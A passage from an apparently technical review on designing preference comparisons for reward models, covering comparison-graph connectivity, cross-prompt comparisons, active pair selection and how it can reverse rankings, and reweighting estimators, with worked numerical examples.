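The chain now does almost as well as the complete graph, where many of the comparisons are between unevenly matched responses. The star does worst. If its center is five points below the best response, the center has about an even chance of losing all 100 of their comparisons, in which case the best response has no finite score. A team can build such a chain only if it already knows roughly how the responses rank, which is one reason to choose pairs adaptively. But the standard error formula assumes the pairs were chosen without this knowledge, since the usual analysis, as Fang and colleagues point out, treats the choice of pairs as independent of the responses' strengths.

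### Larger graphs

Until recently, the theory for large candidate sets mostly covered fairly uniform graphs or relied on conditions that are hard to check. Han and colleagues bound the error for every pair at once in a general graph. With n responses and true scores that stay within a fixed range, the error in a gap is at most a constant times

√(R × log n) + (log n)² / λ,

where R is the effective resistance between the two responses and λ is the graph's spectral gap, a measure of how well the whole graph hangs together. The spectral gap is small if only a few comparisons join two large groups of responses. The bound holds with high probability as n grows, provided λ grows faster than (log n)². It places no upper limit on how unevenly a team spreads its comparisons.

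Han and colleagues also show that in a well-connected graph where annotators compare each pair at most once, the resistance between two responses depends almost entirely on how often each one appears. With nearly even preferences, the variance of the estimated gap between responses i and j is about 4/d(i) + 4/d(j), where d(i) is the number of comparisons that include i. For a random graph of a thousand responses with 40 comparisons each, the gaps would have standard errors of about 0.45, and the graph would require 20,000 comparisons. Reducing the standard errors to 0.2 would require 100,000. This approximation fails for a chain, because the responses at its two ends can each have many comparisons and still be many links apart.

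The second term in the bound can matter even when the first is tiny. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, annotators compare two central responses with each of many outer ones, but never with each other. With 10,000 outer responses and 100 comparisons per pair, their formula gives a standard error of 0.003 and a bias of 0.0075 for the gap between the central responses. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would miss the true gap most of the time. Adding outer responses reduces the standard error but not the bias, which falls only with more comparisons per pair. A bias of this size is harmless in a reward, but it could mislead a team that compares two policies through a large shared panel.

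### Connectivity for reward models that share parameters

A reward model doesn't estimate a separate score for every response, so Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for a whole family of reward functions. Take any two functions f and g in the family and calculate

For two reward functions f and g, this ratio is the average squared difference between f's gaps and g's gaps on compared pairs, divided by the variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt.

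The connectivity of the dataset is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If the connectivity is near zero, two reward functions can agree on almost everything annotators compared and still disagree about the responses the team will use the reward on.

If each response has its own score and the test weights all responses equally, the measure is equivalent to the spectral gap of the graph, with each edge weighted by how often that pair is compared. For the ten responses, the complete graph's value is twice the star's and about 20 times the chain's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it is low when the compared responses hardly differ in some combination of features.

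Pukdee and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the score gaps is at most a complexity term divided by the connectivity. They tested the idea on 16 synthetic items with a known reward, varying whether the rejected responses were mostly poor or mostly good. Either extreme gave low connectivity, which reliably predicted poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because the measure describes the worst case in the family and the true reward may be easier to learn. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped when the true gaps were large, but not when they were small, because sampling errors then reversed too many pairs.

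A team can treat a low value of the measure as a warning. It can't simply maximize the measure, though, because the optimization in the experiment used the true reward, which is what the team is trying to learn. The measure also depends on the test responses, so a dataset that is well connected for one use can be badly connected for another.

### The error that more data does not remove

Resistance and connectivity describe sampling error, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but not the shift caused by misspecification. In the population of 100, a team that compares only A–B and B–C learns a gap of about 2.40 between A and C, while a team that compares all three pairs equally often learns 0.96. If the first team splits 900 comparisons evenly between its two pairs, its estimate has a standard error of 0.18. With 90,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.018, but the estimate stays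 near 2.40. Both teams would eventually report narrow confidence intervals that don't overlap.

Low resistance therefore doesn't show whether the indirect evidence agrees with the direct evidence. The team can check this only if the graph has loops, and the star and the chain have none. Adding one comparison between the ends of a chain closes a loop, so the team can compare the reward difference estimated directly with the sum of the differences along the chain. A complete graph of ten responses contains 120 triangles, which gives the team many more chances to notice a poor fit.

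### One small graph per prompt

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph for a whole reward dataset is a collection of separate pieces, one per prompt, and each piece is often a single pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. A typical reward dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, which is too few to connect them all because that takes at least N − 1.

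Such data can determine a shared function of the text, usually a neural network fitted to all prompts together, but not a separate score for each response. If thousands of comparisons on different prompts favor the politer response, the network learns to reward politeness, even in responses nobody has judged. Sun and colleagues prove that the differences between a suitable network's scores converge to the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a true reward exists and varies smoothly with the features, so it doesn't cover a population whose preferences no single reward describes.

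Same-prompt comparisons also leave each prompt's zero point undetermined. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, cancels out of every difference, so the data can't determine its weight. This doesn't affect the trained policy, but it matters if a team wants to use one threshold to reject bad answers to any prompt. *WildReward* (2026) notes that most reward model benchmarks test only the ranking of responses within a prompt. It measures how often a response that users liked scores higher than one they disliked, where the two may answer different prompts.

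### Comparing responses to different prompts

One remedy is to show annotators responses to two different prompts and ask which serves its own prompt better. Sun and colleagues argue that these comparisons should also produce more accurate labels, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their model, the chance of a correct label is the logistic function of the true gap in quality. If the scores of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1, they label 72.5% of different-prompt pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

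The experiments used six small language models and two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied 40,000 noisy labels for training new reward models, each of which picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons between responses to different prompts picked better responses than those trained on comparisons within the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers instead paired the best and worst of ten responses, same-prompt comparisons did about as well. Randomly drawn pairs had quality gaps almost as small as those of the deliberately similar pairs, so cross-prompt comparisons might also help with ordinary datasets.

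The labels came from a reward model that scores every response on a single scale, which guaranteed that comparisons across prompts were meaningful. People may have no such scale when one response is a poem and the other is tax advice. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that comparing across prompts is reasonable if human judgments follow a single numerical reward, most clearly when the two prompts differ only in wording. It warns that the reward may change so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns on one doesn't transfer to another.

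Cross-prompt comparisons also leave the graph as isolated pairs if each response appears only once. They still help, because their feature differences include features that cancel out when both responses answer the same prompt. If responses appear repeatedly, cross-prompt comparisons also introduce new opponents. When the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, the order of two responses to one prompt can then depend on how each fares against responses to unrelated prompts, just as the order of A and B depends on C.

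### The direction and length of feature differences

When responses share parameters, the number of comparisons per pair no longer shows how much influence each comparison has. Suppose the reward is θ · φ, where φ is a response's list of fixed features and θ is the list of weights to be learned. A comparison of i with j enters the loss only through the difference z = φ(i) − φ(j), and the best weights satisfy

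Σ w(i, j) × [p(i, j) − σ(θ · z)] × z = 0,

with each pair counted once. This is the balance condition with every error multiplied by z. The direction of z determines which combination of weights a comparison affects, and its length determines how strongly. An error on a pair whose features are far apart counts for more than an equal error on two similar responses. Many comparisons in roughly the same direction also add up, even if every pair in them is different.

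Neural reward models have a similar bias. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of the training update from a comparison depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Two nearly identical responses with one crucial difference may therefore produce only a small update, even if the model ranks them wrongly.

A learned reward can rank responses differently from its only annotator when some compared pairs have much larger feature differences than others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with two features, which works with the following numbers. The annotator's score for a response is half its first feature plus its second. Response X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1), so the annotator ranks them X, Z, Y. The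 team fits a linear reward to all three comparisons but limits the sum of its squared weights to 1. The weights that minimize the loss are about 1.00 and 0.06, which put Y above Z. Weights of 0.45 and 0.89 would reproduce all three preferences, but their total loss is 1.68 instead of 1.34. The feature differences in the two comparisons with X are at least seven times as long as the difference between Y and Z, and they lie almost entirely along the first feature, so the fit puts most of the limited weight on that feature.

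With several annotators, disagreements keep the weights finite without an explicit limit, because a large reward gap on a disputed pair makes the loss on the minority's answers too high. Earlier work by Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a linear reward can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A and the data include every pair. A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily prevent this reversal. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters.

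They then change the data instead of the model. Suppose every annotator's preferences follow a linear reward, and the feature differences between compared options all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. If at least two annotators have different reward directions, then whenever all annotators prefer one option to another, the fitted linear reward ranks it higher, even if that pair is not in the data.

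The proof uses symmetry. For weights of a given size, each annotator's share of the loss depends only on the angle between the fitted direction and that annotator's own, and it falls as the angle narrows. If the fitted reward contradicted a unanimous preference, a suitable rotation toward the direction everyone prefers would bring it closer to every annotator's direction without changing its size. This would lower the total loss, so the original reward could not have been the best fit.

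Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail even with uniform directions if differences are longer in some directions than others. Unanimity still holds if lengths vary at random, independently of direction and annotator. Even under ideal conditions, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because with two camps a majority rule would jump from one camp's direction to the other's as soon as support passed 50%, and a compromise may be preferable.

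Dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss easily makes the lengths equal. This leaves a linear annotator's preferences unchanged, although the fitted weights no longer have their usual Bradley–Terry interpretation. Making the directions uniform is much harder. A language model can have thousands of features, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet say how many comparisons would come close enough to uniform. Uniformity also depends on how the features are scaled, since doubling one feature makes evenly spread differences uneven. The result is best read as a reason to look for badly overrepresented directions, since a team couldn't certify that it had achieved uniformity.

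### Choosing a layout

For a small set of responses that matter individually, such as the candidates in an audit, few designs improve on comparing all pairs equally often. This design measures every gap about equally well if preferences are close, gives the fitted order a clear meaning as the Borda order, and provides many loops for checking the fit. Having several annotators judge each pair makes the results more likely to meet Ford's condition, which a team can check before fitting by confirming that a chain of wins leads from each response to every other.

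For a larger set, drawing both responses at random from one chosen distribution keeps most of these advantages. The team can choose the number of comparisons per response based on the smallest gap it needs to detect. It should then calculate the effective resistance for the pairs it cares about, since a random graph with few comparisons can leave some responses connected to the rest by a single edge.

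A star makes sense if its center is the alternative every response should beat, such as the current policy's answer, and the candidates are close to it in quality. A chain is useful mainly for responses that differ widely and whose rough order is already known. In either case, the team should set aside some comparisons to close loops.

A budget of 900 comparisons could cover 900 prompts once each, or all six pairs of four responses on 150 prompts. The first plan trains the reward model on more kinds of text, but no prompt has a loop of comparisons, so any test of the fit must rely on the shared features. A reasonable compromise is to compare one pair on most prompts and every pair on a random sample of prompts, with several annotators per pair in the sample and most of the budget going to the single comparisons. Before collecting the rest of the comparisons, the team can scale the feature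 differences to equal length and run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. If the distinctions the reward has to make lie in directions with almost no variation, the team needs different pairs, because the model would learn those distinctions slowly from more comparisons of the same kind.

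## Selecting the next comparison adaptively

A team that fixes all its comparisons in advance will ask annotators about some pairs whose outcome it can already predict. If 40 annotators in a row have preferred one response to another, the next answer will probably add little, while a closer pair may still be undecided. Active query selection means choosing the next pair based on the answers so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats it as a sequential design problem in which each comparison should improve the estimated reward as much as possible within a limited annotation budget.

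The team usually labels a first batch, fits a reward model, calculates a value for every pair it could ask about next, sends the most valuable pairs to annotators, and fits again. How often each pair is compared then depends on the fitted scores, which depend on earlier answers. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, the selection rule helps determine which reward the team learns.

### The closest predicted pair

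The simplest rule picks the pair whose outcome the current reward model finds hardest to predict. Write q for the fitted probability that one response beats the other. The rule maximizes the entropy

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is largest when q is 50%, so it picks the pair with the smallest gap between fitted scores. It favors edges between neighbors in the current ranking, and with many responses the comparison graph comes to resemble a chain.

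This rule assumes that the fitted probabilities are correct. It also ignores how often annotators have already compared a pair, so it can keep selecting an evenly matched pair even after a thousand answers. *Reviving The Classics* contrasts this rule with the opposite one, which picks the pair with the largest fitted gap and tends to compare extreme responses with many others.

### Expected information and D-optimality

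A more careful rule separates uncertainty about the scores from unpredictability that would remain even if the scores were known. The team keeps a probability distribution over possible sets of scores, and each set implies its own q for a pair. Writing E for the average over that distribution, the expected information from asking about the pair is

H(E[q]) − E[H(q)].

Suppose two pairs both have an average q of 50%. For one pair, every plausible set of scores gives 50%, so the two terms are equal and the answer would provide no information. For the other, half the plausible sets give 90% and half give 10%. The first term is then 0.69 and the second is 0.33, so the expected information is 0.37 (calculated before rounding). *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this rule for comparisons between sequences of an agent's states and actions.

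D-optimality comes from the classical theory of experimental design. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and z is the difference between two responses' features, the information matrix is

M = Σ n(i, j) × q(1 − q) × z zᵀ,

where n(i, j) is the number of comparisons of i with j. The rule chooses comparisons that make the determinant of M as large as possible, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by

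1 + q(1 − q) × zᵀM⁻¹z.

The last factor, zᵀM⁻¹z, is the current variance of the gap between the two scores. A pair is therefore valuable when its outcome is hard to predict and its gap is poorly measured. If each response has its own score, this variance equals the effective resistance between the two responses. When the uncertainty is small, the expected information is about ½q(1 − q)zᵀM⁻¹z, so the two rules choose nearly the same pairs. Both return to neglected pairs, because each comparison of a pair lowers the value of comparing it again.

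Both rules still calculate q and the variance as if the Bradley–Terry model were true, so they count indirect evidence at full value even if it contradicts the direct evidence. D-optimality also favors long feature differences in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly, and long differences already have more influence on the fit. In a two-dimensional simulation in *Reviving The Classics*, D-optimality often compared many points with a single anchor.

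That study treats the outputs of a neural reward model's last hidden layer as fixed features, although retraining the model changes them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

### Pairs from the current policy

Other rules choose comparisons by what the policy is likely to write. The simplest samples both responses from the current policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that draws one response from the policy and the other uniformly from the remaining candidates. With m candidates and policy probabilities π, the pair frequency of i and j is

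[π(i) + π(j)] / (m − 1).

Every pair that includes a likely response is compared often. The rule itself requires no assumptions about how people choose. The paper's analysis assumes that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, but users' scores can differ in any way, so the population as a whole may not fit the model.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) adds two modified versions of the current policy. One multiplies each response's probability by exp(r), where r is the current policy's implicit reward for that response, and then rescales, so high-reward responses become more likely. The other uses exp(−r), which makes them less likely. Half the time the method draws both responses from the current policy, and half the time it draws one from each modified version. Generating a pair takes an average of three model runs instead of two, and the labeling cost doesn't change.

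In the theoretical version, which adjusts the half-and-half split for each prompt, the pair frequency works out as proportional to

π(i) × π(j) / [q(1 − q)].

Among responses that the policy generates equally often, the method therefore favors pairs with large score gaps, unlike the closest-pair rule. A pair with a gap of 2 appears about 2.4 times as often as a pair with equal scores. The extra weight compensates for the flattening of the logistic function at large gaps. As a result, a step that lowers the DPO loss also approximately raises the true objective, which is reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a single true reward.

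### How selection reverses A and B

In the population of 100, a majority of 55 prefers A to B, but B does much better than A against C. Suppose a team starts with 100 comparisons of each pair and then collects 700 more using the closest-pair rule. If the first 300 answers match the population's win probabilities, the fitted scores are 1.25 for B, 0.96 for A and 0 for C. A and B are the closest pair, and they remain the closest however often annotators compare them. The rule therefore assigns all 700 comparisons to A–B, bringing its total to 800, while A–C and B–C stay at 100 each.

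The balance condition requires each response's fitted wins to equal its actual wins. A and B have each been compared with C 100 times, so whichever has more total wins must have the higher score.

| Response | Wins with 800, 100 and 100 comparisons | Wins with equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 440 + 60 = 500 | 183 + 200 = 383 |
| B | 360 + 90 = 450 | 150 + 300 = 450 |
| C | 40 + 10 = 50 | 133 + 33 = 167 |

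For every 100 comparisons of A with B, A gains a net 10 wins over B. When A and B are each compared with C 100 times, B gains a net 30 wins over A. Under the active plan, A gains 80 from the comparisons with B and loses 30 from those with C, so A comes first.

The exact scores under the active plan are 1.16 for A and 1.04 for B. With these scores, A should win 424 times against B and 76 times against C, which adds up to the correct total of 500. The fit is off by 2 percentage points on A–B and by 16 points on each pair with C, because the rule has put most of the weight on A–B. This is consistent with Pukdee and colleagues' theorem.

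Other rules lead to different frequencies in the same population. The next table shows the order fitted with unlimited data at each set of frequencies. For the policy-based rule, the table uses the variant from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and a policy that outputs B 95% of the time and A otherwise.

| Rule | A–B | A–C | B–C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
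| Equal sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% | B, by 0.29 |
| Closest pair, after 100 of each | 80% | 10% | 10% | A, by 0.12 |
| Largest gap, after 100 of each | 10% | 10% | 80% | B, by 0.60 |
| D-optimality | 38% | 34% | 28% | B, by 0.22 |
| One response from the policy | 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | A, by 0.14 |

D-optimality stays close to equal sampling here because repeating a well-measured pair adds little to the criterion. This holds for three responses with separate scores, but it may not hold for a neural reward model, where D-optimality selects pairs with large feature differences much more often.

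When both responses are drawn from the current policy, the response with the highest learned reward can change from one round to the next. Suppose the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, and the team trains a policy on the equal-sampling reward with β at 0.1. The new policy writes B about 95% of the time, A about 5% and C almost never. In the next batch, almost every comparison between different responses is A against B. A reward fitted to that batch alone scores A 0.20 higher than B, and a policy trained on it would write A about 88% of the time.

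### Why the stopping test passes

Active procedures often stop when the leading response is far enough ahead of the next one relative to the standard error. After the 1,000 comparisons in the example, A leads by 0.12 with a standard error of 0.07, which is not enough to stop, so the team would compare A and B again under the closest-pair rule. After another 100 comparisons, A's lead would be 0.13, or about 1.96 standard errors. That is roughly the threshold for a conventional 95% test, at which the team could stop and declare A the winner.

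A team that had compared all pairs equally often would also pass the test, but with the opposite result. After 1,000 comparisons, B would lead by 0.29, about three standard errors. Each test correctly measures the sampling error around the scores that its own comparison frequencies lead to, but neither shows whether different frequencies would have led to other scores.

The active team's data contain evidence of the poor fit. A beat C in 60 of 100 comparisons, but the fit predicts 76, a discrepancy of nearly four standard errors. The stopping test uses only the A–B gap, so it doesn't detect this. The selection rule also collects few comparisons of the pairs that would reveal the poor fit, and a greedier rule would collect even fewer. With 980 comparisons of A–B and 10 of each other pair, the discrepancy on A–C would be about 17 percentage points with a standard error of 13, which could easily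 be chance.

Educational testing has faced a related problem, since examiners also rank essays by pairwise comparison. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 warning by Bramley that choosing pairs adaptively inflates the usual measure of reliability.

### How early answers steer later queries

The closest-pair rule can also turn a small chance variation into a permanent difference. Suppose two teams each begin with 10 comparisons per pair from the population of 100. In both teams' data, A and B split their comparisons 5 to 5 and B beats C 9 times. A beats C 6 times in the first team's data, which is the expected number, but only 4 times in the second team's. A result of 4 or fewer happens about one time in six.

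For the first team, A and B are the closest pair, so the rule selects them for comparison. As answers accumulate, A moves 0.20 ahead of B, and they remain the closest pair.

The second team's fit puts A only 0.28 above C and 0.71 below B, so the rule selects A–C instead. The new answers raise A's lead over C to 0.41, but B is still 0.65 above A, so A–C remains the closest pair and the rule doesn't go back to A–B. The second team ends up ranking B first, although it used the same rule and annotators as the first team and only two of its starting answers were different.

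This calculation assumes that later answers match the population's rates. By chance, A could win enough comparisons against C for the second team to switch to another pair, so an unlucky start isn't always permanent. Under a fixed plan, two early answers would lose their influence as the data grew, because they could not change which questions came next.

### Experiments with language models

*Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates for 500 random prompts. The researchers then measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. D-optimality and a version that also counts information from earlier rounds performed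 best and varied least between runs. Both did better with small batches and frequent retraining. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so all responses were scored on one scale, and the researchers simulated their two-dimensional example from the Bradley–Terry model. Neither test included a population with conflicting preferences, so neither could show the reversal.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on preference labels simulated from a separate reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption. In one experiment, they collected a large new batch of comparisons and trained on it. PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, and therefore about 40% fewer labels. Its final objective was −12.30, compared with −13.68 for ordinary sampling from the policy and −12.80 for the best alternative. When they collected new labels at every training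 step, PILAF scored −6.42 and ordinary sampling −7.11. The rewards were almost the same, but PILAF's policy had moved less far from the reference. These savings are useful if a single reward describes the annotators, as the simulation guaranteed.

An earlier study, *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), also assumes in its proofs that preferences are a logistic function of reward differences. Feng and colleagues say its sampling formula is similar to theirs but has several extra settings to choose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects response pairs actively but takes its labels from a language model's ratings. A judge that gives each response one rating can't produce a preference cycle, so these labels are also a poor test for the hazard.

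Jayasinghe and colleagues tested six selection methods on synthetic items instead of language model responses, with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item. They simulated each answer by adding random normal noise to both items' qualities and choosing the item with the higher result. They then fitted a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a distribution over scores. The simulation differs slightly from the Bradley–Terry model but still places every item on one scale. The closest-pair rule recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise, a rule that maximizes the expected separation between items did better.

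Their convergence experiments used answers simulated from the Bradley–Terry model. After 450 comparisons among 15 items, the closest-pair rule had selected only 49% of the 105 possible pairs, and the separation rule 66%. When the researchers chose a random pair 20% of the time, coverage rose to 72% and 81%, respectively. Accuracy hardly changed, and the purely greedy versions sometimes did slightly better. This is expected when the model holds, because comparisons of other pairs then give correct indirect evidence about the missing ones. Their convergence theorem requires both that every pair keep a positive share of the comparisons and that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

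Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a closely related hazard in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. A language model that labels comparisons may differ from people in ways that cancel out on an ordinary sample but might not when pairs are selected actively. Suppose a judge favors the longer response by 10 points too much on half the pairs and by 10 points too little on the other half, so its average error is zero. If the selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the average error becomes 6 points in favor of length.

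Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's deviations together with the human reward, and choose pairs that help distinguish the two. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena data, with 17 judges and 15 budgets. It reduced their estimate of the policy's loss by 29.1% relative to a design that ignored the deviations when choosing pairs, and it predicted held-out human preferences better. The data include real human votes, so the test is more informative than a pure simulation. But the method still models those votes with a Bradley–Terry reward, and the comparison measures the benefit of allowing for judge bias, so the test doesn't show whether selection changed which human preferences the reward represented.

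Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, deal with misspecification more directly. They want to send each prompt to the language model that will answer it best. Their target is the set of Bradley–Terry scores closest to the true win probabilities. They define it before choosing how to sample, so the selection rule doesn't change the target. None of the rules in the earlier experiments was designed to ensure this. They choose pairs by estimated uncertainty and then correct the estimate for departures from the model. In simulations and on three datasets of language model evaluations, their method needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling to identify the best models.

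### Chatbot Arena's sampling rule

An early large-scale use of active selection for language models had already taken the target seriously. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models between April 2023 and January 2024. The site first concentrated votes on models of similar performance. The researchers then developed a rule that chooses each pair with probability proportional to the expected reduction in the width of its confidence interval:

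√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes on the pair and v is the estimated variance for its win probability. For a given v, the expression shrinks as n grows, so the rule turns back to pairs with few votes. It aims to estimate every win probability, and it doesn't concentrate on close pairs for their own sake.

To estimate the win probabilities to a precision of 0.2, the rule needed 4,400 votes, while random sampling needed 6,800. The reduction was much smaller for the Bradley–Terry scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400 for a precision of 0.3. Chiang and colleagues obtained these figures by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from it. The test therefore measures efficiency when the model holds and could not have shown a reversal.

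The researchers weighted the votes so that the scores would approach those from equal sampling whether or not the model held. Their confidence intervals for the win probabilities also require every pair's selection probability to stay above some minimum.

### When active selection is worth using

Active selection is easiest to defend when a single set of scores describes the annotators well. Suppose A, B and C had true scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0. The 800, 100 and 100 plan would then measure the gap between A and B as precisely as about 1,800 comparisons divided equally, and both plans would approach the same scores. A team might reasonably expect a single set of scores to fit if its annotators apply a detailed rubric that leaves little room for taste, and if a pilot with complete sets of comparisons has found no important misfit.

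Active selection can also be right when the model fits badly, if the team wants to know about one pair. With 800 comparisons of A and B, the share of annotators who prefer A has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points with 333 comparisons. This share doesn't depend on any assumption about C if the team reports it directly instead of inferring it from the fitted scores.

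Sampling from the policy suits a team that wants a reward favoring responses people prefer to the policy's current output. With that goal, if the policy never writes C, the majority preference for A over B should determine which of the two gets the higher reward. The team should draw both responses independently from the policy, without a closest-pair filter, because the filter would change the comparison frequencies again. It also has to accept that the target changes with the policy, as in the example where the policy switched from B to A.

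### Safeguards during collection

The team should write down the intended pair frequencies before it chooses a selection rule. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) shows one way to define a target that makes sense even if the Bradley–Terry model fails. The target is the set of scores whose gaps come closest to the log odds of all the pairs, with each pair counted equally. In the population of 100, this puts B above A by 0.46, no matter how the team later distributes its queries. Choosing between this target and another requires a judgment about what the reward should mean, but the team can make that judgment without seeing any answers.

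Every pair the target includes should then have a minimum probability of selection. A simple method follows the active rule most of the time and otherwise picks a pair uniformly at random. This minimum doesn't by itself prevent the reversal. If the active rule always picks A–B and the team chooses a random pair 30% of the time, the expected counts are exactly 800, 100 and 100. Random choices would have to make up more than 60% of the queries to keep B first in an ordinary fit.

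The floor mainly serves to keep evidence about every pair and allow a later correction, such as inverse-probability weighting, which weights each comparison by one over the probability that its pair was selected. This weighting requires the team to record that probability at each selection. A purely greedy rule gives the chosen pair a probability of one and all others zero, and weighting cannot replace the comparisons that were never collected.

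A team should also set aside a random holdout of comparisons, drawn at the intended frequencies and used in neither the selection rule nor the main fit. In the population of 100, about 140 comparisons of each pair would be enough to put B's expected lead at two standard errors. If the holdout favors B and the actively collected data favor A, the selection rule may have determined the order. A smaller holdout may not be enough to establish the order, but it can still show that the fit predicts the neglected pairs badly.

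The first batch should cover all the pairs in a small candidate set, with enough comparisons that one or two unlucky answers don't change which pair appears closest. The team can then rerun the selection rule in simulation, redrawing the first batch from the observed win probabilities each time. If different first batches lead to different winners, the team should return to a fixed plan or cap the share of any one pair. In the example, keeping A–B below 60% and splitting the rest equally between the other two would preserve the order from equal sampling. The stopping rule should require both a narrow confidence interval and agreement with the holdout.

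## Reweighting the comparisons or changing the estimator

After collecting comparisons, a team can still change how much each one counts. In the population of 100, the closest-pair rule led to 800 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair. The fit put A first, whereas equal frequencies would have put B first. Reweighting the same 1,000 answers can move the fit to the scores that equal frequencies, or other frequencies, would give. The team must either choose which frequencies to imitate and accept more sampling error, or switch to a method that depends less on the frequencies.

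### Choosing a target

A target distribution sets the share of the total weight that each pair should have. The simplest is the uniform target, which gives every pair the same share. It doesn't require predicting how anyone will use the reward, treats all candidates alike, and keeps scores comparable when the sampling rule changes. It suits leaderboards and audits of a few responses. But it gives a comparison between two absurd responses as much weight as a comparison between two good ones.

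A team can instead weight pairs as if it had drawn both responses independently from a reference model, usually the policy it will train. The fitted reward then favors responses that people prefer to that model's output, which is close to what training is meant to increase. But the target changes whenever the reference model changes.

The remaining option is to reweight the comparisons to match the pairs the reward will be used to compare, such as two drafts of the same text. This makes its predictions most accurate on those pairs. The resulting order usually doesn't follow a Borda score, because the two items in such a pair are rarely drawn independently.

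In the population of 100, the choice of target decides which response comes first.

| Target | A–B | A–C | B–C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | B, by 0.29 |
| Reference model that writes A 45%, B 45% and C 10% of the time | 69% | 15% | 15% | A, by 0.06 |
| Use in which 80% of choices are between A and B | 80% | 10% | 10% | A, by 0.12 |

Nothing in the comparisons themselves indicates which target is right.

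### Why the weights work

Write P(i, j) for the probability that the collection procedure selects a pair, and τ(i, j) for the pair's share in the target. The team multiplies the loss on each comparison by τ(i, j) / P(i, j). A pair's expected contribution to the weighted loss is then

P(i, j) × [τ(i, j) / P(i, j)] × (its average loss) = τ(i, j) × (its average loss).

The selection probability cancels, leaving the loss the team would have minimized if it had sampled pairs from the target distribution. If the target is uniform, τ is the same for every pair, so the weight is proportional to 1/P, which is inverse-probability weighting.

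The argument also covers adaptive selection, where P changes after every answer, as long as the team uses the probability that applied when it chose the pair and the annotator's answer does not depend on why the team chose that pair.

If the answers match the population's win probabilities, the 1,000 comparisons become the following.

| Pair | Comparisons | Weight of each | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|
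| A–B | 800 | 1.25 | A 550, B 450 |
| A–C | 100 | 10 | A 600, C 400 |
| B–C | 100 | 10 | B 900, C 100 |

Every pair now has a total weight of 1,000. B has 1,350 weighted wins and A has 1,150, and the fitted scores are 1.25 for B and 0.96 for A, the same as when all pairs are compared equally often.

### The cost in precision

Each comparison with C now counts eight times as much as a comparison of A with B, so chance results in those 200 answers have more influence. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

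(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 3,000² / 21,250 ≈ 424.

The 1,000 weighted comparisons are therefore worth roughly 424 unweighted ones. For the reference-model target in the first table, which is closer to the frequencies the team used, the figure is 932.

The formula is only a rule of thumb because it treats every comparison as equally noisy. A direct calculation shows that the weighted data estimate the gap between A and C as precisely as about 340 evenly divided comparisons would, and the gap between B and C as precisely as about 370. The figure for the gap between A and B is about 890, because the 800 direct comparisons still help.

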